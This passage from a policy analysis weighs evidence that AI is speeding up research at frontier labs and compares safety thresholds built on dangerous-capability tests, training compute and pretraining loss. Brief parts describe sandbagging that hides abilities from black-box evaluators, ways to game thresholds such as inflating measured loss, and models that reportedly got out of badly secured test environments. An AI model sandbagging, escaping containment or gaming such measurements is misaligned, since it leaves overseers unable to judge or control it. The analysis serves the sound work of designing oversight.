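Tadepalli's argument also changes this calculation. If Anthropic expanded experiment compute in step with researchers' productivity, a gain of about 2.7 would be enough for the same acceleration. The measured trend is therefore compatible with anything from a useful assistant to something close to an automated researcher.

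### Tests on open research problems

Direct tests of original research have had less impressive results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tried to answer the central question of a good but unpublished paper and that paper's authors graded its answer. This method avoids narrow tasks, which leave out open-ended research, and blind peer review, which Kirgis and colleagues consider overstretched and partly random.

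The test used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either paper's research question, and the authors clearly rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed the same kinds of failure. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the researchers recorded their predictions before the runs.

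Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach, but they can recognise a shallow answer faster than an outsider. The combination of competent engineering and poor research would be hard to detect with an automatically scored benchmark.

Despite these failures, the same models can still be useful in a laboratory. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own. Post-training a model with known methods is valuable, but easier than inventing a better method.

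### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already shortened its forecasts in the spring. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. An AI system counts as an automated coder when an AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

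According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment led many people to expect automated research sooner. Cotra thinks that, taken at face value, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation that, if the trend in Anthropic's internal data continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

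These forecasts don't independently support METR's conclusions, because they rest on METR's assessment or on data from the same company. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, forecasts based on its assessment are probably too early.

The forecasts also depend on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose research runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of research at the old pace. The first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes a year instead. Cotra finds that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

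### Failed tests against a faster trend

The case for giving the trend more weight is that it measures the outcome that matters. The research tests required agents to replace researchers completely, whereas in a laboratory people can supply the ideas, discard bad results and leave the rest to AI. Even if AI had tripled the output of Anthropic's researchers in this way, agents working alone would probably still have failed the shadow evaluations, so those failures are weak evidence against a large speed-up.

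The tests may also understate what developers can do with AI, because developers have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power than outside evaluators. The software around a model also affects its performance. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Outside evaluators may not have found the best set-up for six days of research.

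The case for the failed tests is strongest against the claim that progress will keep accelerating. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the work it can't do limits the total gain:

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work AI can't do

If people still have to provide ideas and judgment, and these take up 20% of research labour, AI can make researchers at most five times as productive. Cotra's tenfold gain would require that share to be 10% or less. The tests suggest that models lack ideas and judgment, and the benchmarks behind METR's trend mostly don't test them. Researchers may be using AI to get quickly through a backlog of ideas, in which case progress would slow when the backlog ran out.

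Outsiders can also examine the tests in detail. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the agents' logs, whereas METR could not publish most of its best evidence.

The trend deserves more weight in judging whether Anthropic's research has sped up, because failed tests of fully automated research hardly bear on that question. But the tests deserve more weight in judging whether AI can soon continue the work without people, since the trend shows only that people and AI together have made faster progress for about a year. Extending the trend to AI working alone assumes that AI will acquire the abilities the tests found missing.

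Another year of scores will help show whether AI is driving a lasting acceleration. If it is, Anthropic's index should again rise in 2027 by at least as much as it used to rise in two years. If AI was the main cause, that gain should not depend on ever faster growth in experiment compute. A return to the old pace would suggest a temporary boost, for instance from reinforcement learning or a backlog of ideas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power, which would help separate these explanations. Anthropic warns that its figures would shift if developers agreed to slow down, so a drop in pace during such an agreement would be weak evidence about what caused the acceleration.

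New shadow evaluations could settle more of the argument. If authors began to accept agents' answers to new, unpublished questions, there would be much less reason to expect the acceleration to stall for lack of ideas. If they kept rejecting the answers while the index kept rising at the new pace, that would suggest a laboratory can sustain rapid progress without fully automated researchers. If they kept rejecting the answers and the index returned to its old pace, that would support the people who trusted the tests that agents had failed.

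## Safety rules built on tests, computing power or training loss

Developers and governments have to write safety rules before researchers settle such arguments. A rule needs a measurable trigger, and the main candidates are a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, the computing power used to train it, and its training loss. A developer can calculate the computing power before training begins and watch the loss during training, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test.

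### Thresholds on tests

Anthropic published the first company policy built on capability thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers typically specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons. They then test their models for those abilities. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI's highest level is "Critical", which its latest models reached for hacking.

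Developers test only from time to time, so a safety margin sets the alarm below the dangerous level to cover growth between tests. If ability grows at a steady rate, the alarm should be at

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(months between tests ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do eight-hour hacking tasks, and its developer tests every six months. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the alarm should be set at 3.3 hours. With the 2.9 months that larger token budgets imply, it should be set at 1.9 hours. If the developer used the slower rate when the faster one was correct, it could pass a model that can do tasks of just under 3.3 hours and have one that can do nearly 14-hour tasks by the next test.

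Early versions of Anthropic's policy tied the interval between tests to both computing power and time. The company had to test again after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. The first version also required new tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, and the second changed this to six months' worth of such gains. Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If training compute itself grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold, and a fourfold rise takes about five months, which falls between the two time limits. The compute trigger is useful because it comes sooner when progress in training speeds up. But the developer has to estimate how much better methods add to effective compute, and the safety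 margin still depends on how much a dangerous ability can grow during a fourfold rise.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.0, requires the company to publish a report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the precautions against it, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. Outside experts must review the assessment under certain conditions. Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about how to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, particularly in biology. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but says the value of the change depends on how Anthropic implements it and how its competitors react.

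No margin works if an ability grows in jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". For example, in AISI's tests on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, so an alarm set at a 10% success rate would have given no more warning than one set at 90%.

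Companies need a forecast to set a margin, but a forecast can also replace the test. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI abilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research. If a forecast can trigger a threshold, a company can act earlier, but outsiders can't check its decision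 by testing a model.

Developers also use tests to justify releasing a model, which is harder than using them to raise an alarm. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all defend their releases partly by citing an upper bound on the risk. A low score on a hard test can support such a bound if the evaluators did enough to draw out the model's ability, but the test can no longer do so once the best models saturate it. The article suggests measuring models on unsolved problems. These would take longer to saturate, but a model could fail all of them and still be able to break into a badly defended company.

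A company could stay below a threshold without falsifying anything by giving the model a small token budget, using poor software or making only a few attempts at each task. It could also change the threshold. The August report contains updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, because a threshold written two years ago may describe the danger badly, but a voluntary policy leaves the decision to the company.

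### What outside evaluators can check

Independent tests make such manipulation harder if the evaluators have enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. With white-box access, evaluators can study everything inside the model and train it further. Evaluators with no access before release are in the worst position because they have to test the public version, whose safeguards can hide what the model can do. Limits on the number of requests may also leave them with too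 few results to be statistically meaningful.

Sandbagging is much harder to detect without permission to train the model. An evaluator with black-box access is in roughly the same position as the blue team in the first round of the auditing contest, when it could not yet use fine-tuning to expose a hidden ability.

Evaluators' time is often just as limited. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. By comparison, METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can hardly design a new one for an unexpected ability or find out why a run failed. Charnock and colleagues note that more time would also reduce false alarms, since evaluators could rerun tests that gave surprising results.

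Developers have reasons for limiting access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. A version without safeguards would also be useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them.

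The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and suggest that black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. But the developer would decide which updates are minor, and might have counted the later version of Claude Mythos Preview as one despite its better hacking results.

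### Thresholds on training compute

A compute threshold avoids most disputes about testing. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. The developer knows this before training starts, so a regulator could in principle require precautions, or forbid the run, before any dangerous ability exists. But the developer can also choose a slightly smaller model or less text to stay below the threshold.

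A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If training methods keep improving at Ho and colleagues' rate of a factor of six a year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two, so a threshold of 10²⁵ will miss more of the dangerous models. It will also produce more false alarms, because more ordinary models will exceed it as computing power gets cheaper.

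Outsiders have also misjudged how much compute the best models need. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that covered only models above that threshold would have missed them.

Computing power used after training weakens the threshold further. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models' benchmark scores with their training compute and the number of tokens they used to answer. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can match a larger one if it uses about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much compute on each answer. The token counts for one science benchmark imply a smaller factor of about 14. A model trained with about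 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that a 10²⁵ model reached with 111,300. Both figures are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier, in which a tenfold reduction in training compute requires 10 to 100 times more compute in use.

Paying 25 times as much per request would be ruinous for a company that answers billions of requests, but an attacker might need only one success. If an attempt on a network costs $10 with the larger model, an equally effective attempt with the smaller one would cost $250.

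But extra tokens can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. How well tokens replace training compute also varies between tasks. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a hard benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more. Breaking into a network is a long and difficult task, so a smaller model may struggle to make up the difference with extra tokens, and the threshold may work better for hacking than the factor of 25 suggests.

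Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about compute that developers use to produce training data. A developer can use a lot of computing power to have a model produce careful solutions to hard problems, then train a new model of about the same size on those solutions. If the new model is better, the developer can repeat the process. A rule that counts only the final training run would ignore the compute used to produce the data. The evidence that developers are doing this on a large scale is circumstantial, but the practice is getting much cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year.

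A separate limit on post-training would close part of the gap. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those above 10²². It would also prohibit post-training above 10²³ operations, even on a model that was legal to train.

### Limits on training loss

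In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by the loss they reach in pretraining, the main stage of training on text and code. This loss reflects better training methods as well as larger amounts of compute. He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

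Perplexity is another way to express the same loss. If a model gives each actual next token a probability p, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A log-perplexity of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which developers normally keep secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

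Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to data from 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

The acceleration may be less sharp than it looks. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which the company admits is small, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on compute thresholds, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token unless the measurement is corrected for it. Mowshowitz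 doubts that such problems explain the acceleration.

Loss has advantages as a trigger. Developers can use scaling laws to predict it before a run starts, then watch it during the run and stop at the limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss, unlike benchmarks, has not saturated. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods that leave compute unchanged. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason.

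Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan does not think it works as a limit by itself, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

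| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

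Lorica reports that Kaplan's reply raised two other problems. A limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models.

Most of the examples in the table come from the period when reinforcement learning produced most of OpenAI's progress. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have held back little except GPT-4.5. Loss has been falling quickly again since early 2026, so a limit adopted now would slow OpenAI down more than a similar limit would have in 2024, at least until developers shifted more of their effort to reinforcement learning.

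### Where to set the limit, and how to cheat

According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties with the proposal. One is that it neglects progress outside pretraining. Another is that developers can't directly compare their losses, because each measures them on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily solve this second problem by making a shared dataset.

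It is also hard to connect a particular loss with a particular danger before any model has reached that loss. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and nobody can yet say whether a model at 0.70 will be much better at hacking than one at 0.72.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if that minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

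Developers usually want a model to look good, but a limit on loss would also give them a reason to make its measured loss high. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but less obvious versions are possible. Suppose a developer trains a model to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens has a loss of 20.7, which raises the average by about 0.2. A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.70 would then appear to be at about GPT-4's level. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might need to train the model further to undo the trick. If a developer changed its training objective for legitimate reasons, it might be unclear whether this counted as cheating.

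Better methods that developers discover but can't use would also build up while the limit was in force. At a sixfold improvement a year, a developer that waited a year could then train a model that would have needed six times the compute under the old methods. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because the delay is valuable in itself and the built-up progress makes things worse only if the later burst does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer to restrict work on better pretraining methods too. They also think further training could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss alone would not hold for long.

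Kaplan proposes three measures in place of a single limit on loss. According to Faisal, these are a score for general capability after all training, such as the capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the numbers for models that the public can't use. The estimate of AI's effect on research speed is the hardest to provide, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

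Developers can also slow down without agreeing on a measure. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Delaying pretraining postpones the next model's abilities, while pausing releases keeps finished models from the public but not from the company's staff.

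### One model under three rules

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and reaches a log-perplexity of 0.80, which is unremarkable for late 2026. The developer then spends another 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning with hacking exercises. Afterwards, the model takes over a simulated company network in 60% of attempts when allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

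| Rule | When it could act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ | before pretraining | no alarm (total 9 × 10²⁴) |
| Log-perplexity below 0.70 | during pretraining | no alarm (0.80) |
| Success on a hacking range | after reinforcement learning | alarm, if the test is good enough |

The compute rule narrowly misses the model, which a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ would have covered. The limit on loss has a more basic flaw, because the developer measures pretraining loss before the model learns to hack, and no amount of later reinforcement learning changes that loss from 0.80. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, and raising it to 0.80 would also stop every other model of ordinary quality.

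The test can reveal the danger only if evaluators give the model enough attempts and tokens. With ten attempts at the full budget, they would almost certainly see at least one success, but they might see none if each attempt were limited to 2.5 million tokens. Even a good test comes after the model has learned to hack. By then someone could steal the model, or it could get out of a badly secured test environment, as several models did in the summer of 2026.

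Kaplan's proposal might not cover this model either. Specialising a model in hacking may raise its score on a general index only slightly, and the other two measures concern monitoring and AI research. Kaplan mainly wanted to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, so the plan would need a separate hacking test.

The opposite case is a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 that has had almost no further training. The limit on loss would stop it, although the model might do poorly on a hacking test. Even so, the model may need only a short period of reinforcement learning to become dangerous, and stopping it early prevents that.

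Regulators could also use compute to decide when developers must test. If they treated MIRI's figure of 10²³ operations of post-training as a trigger for retesting instead of a ban, the imagined developer would have to run new hacking tests, because it used ten times that amount. But some improvements would not reach the trigger. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques for improving a finished model use less than 1% of its original training compute. For this model, 1% is 8 × 10²² operations, which is below the trigger.
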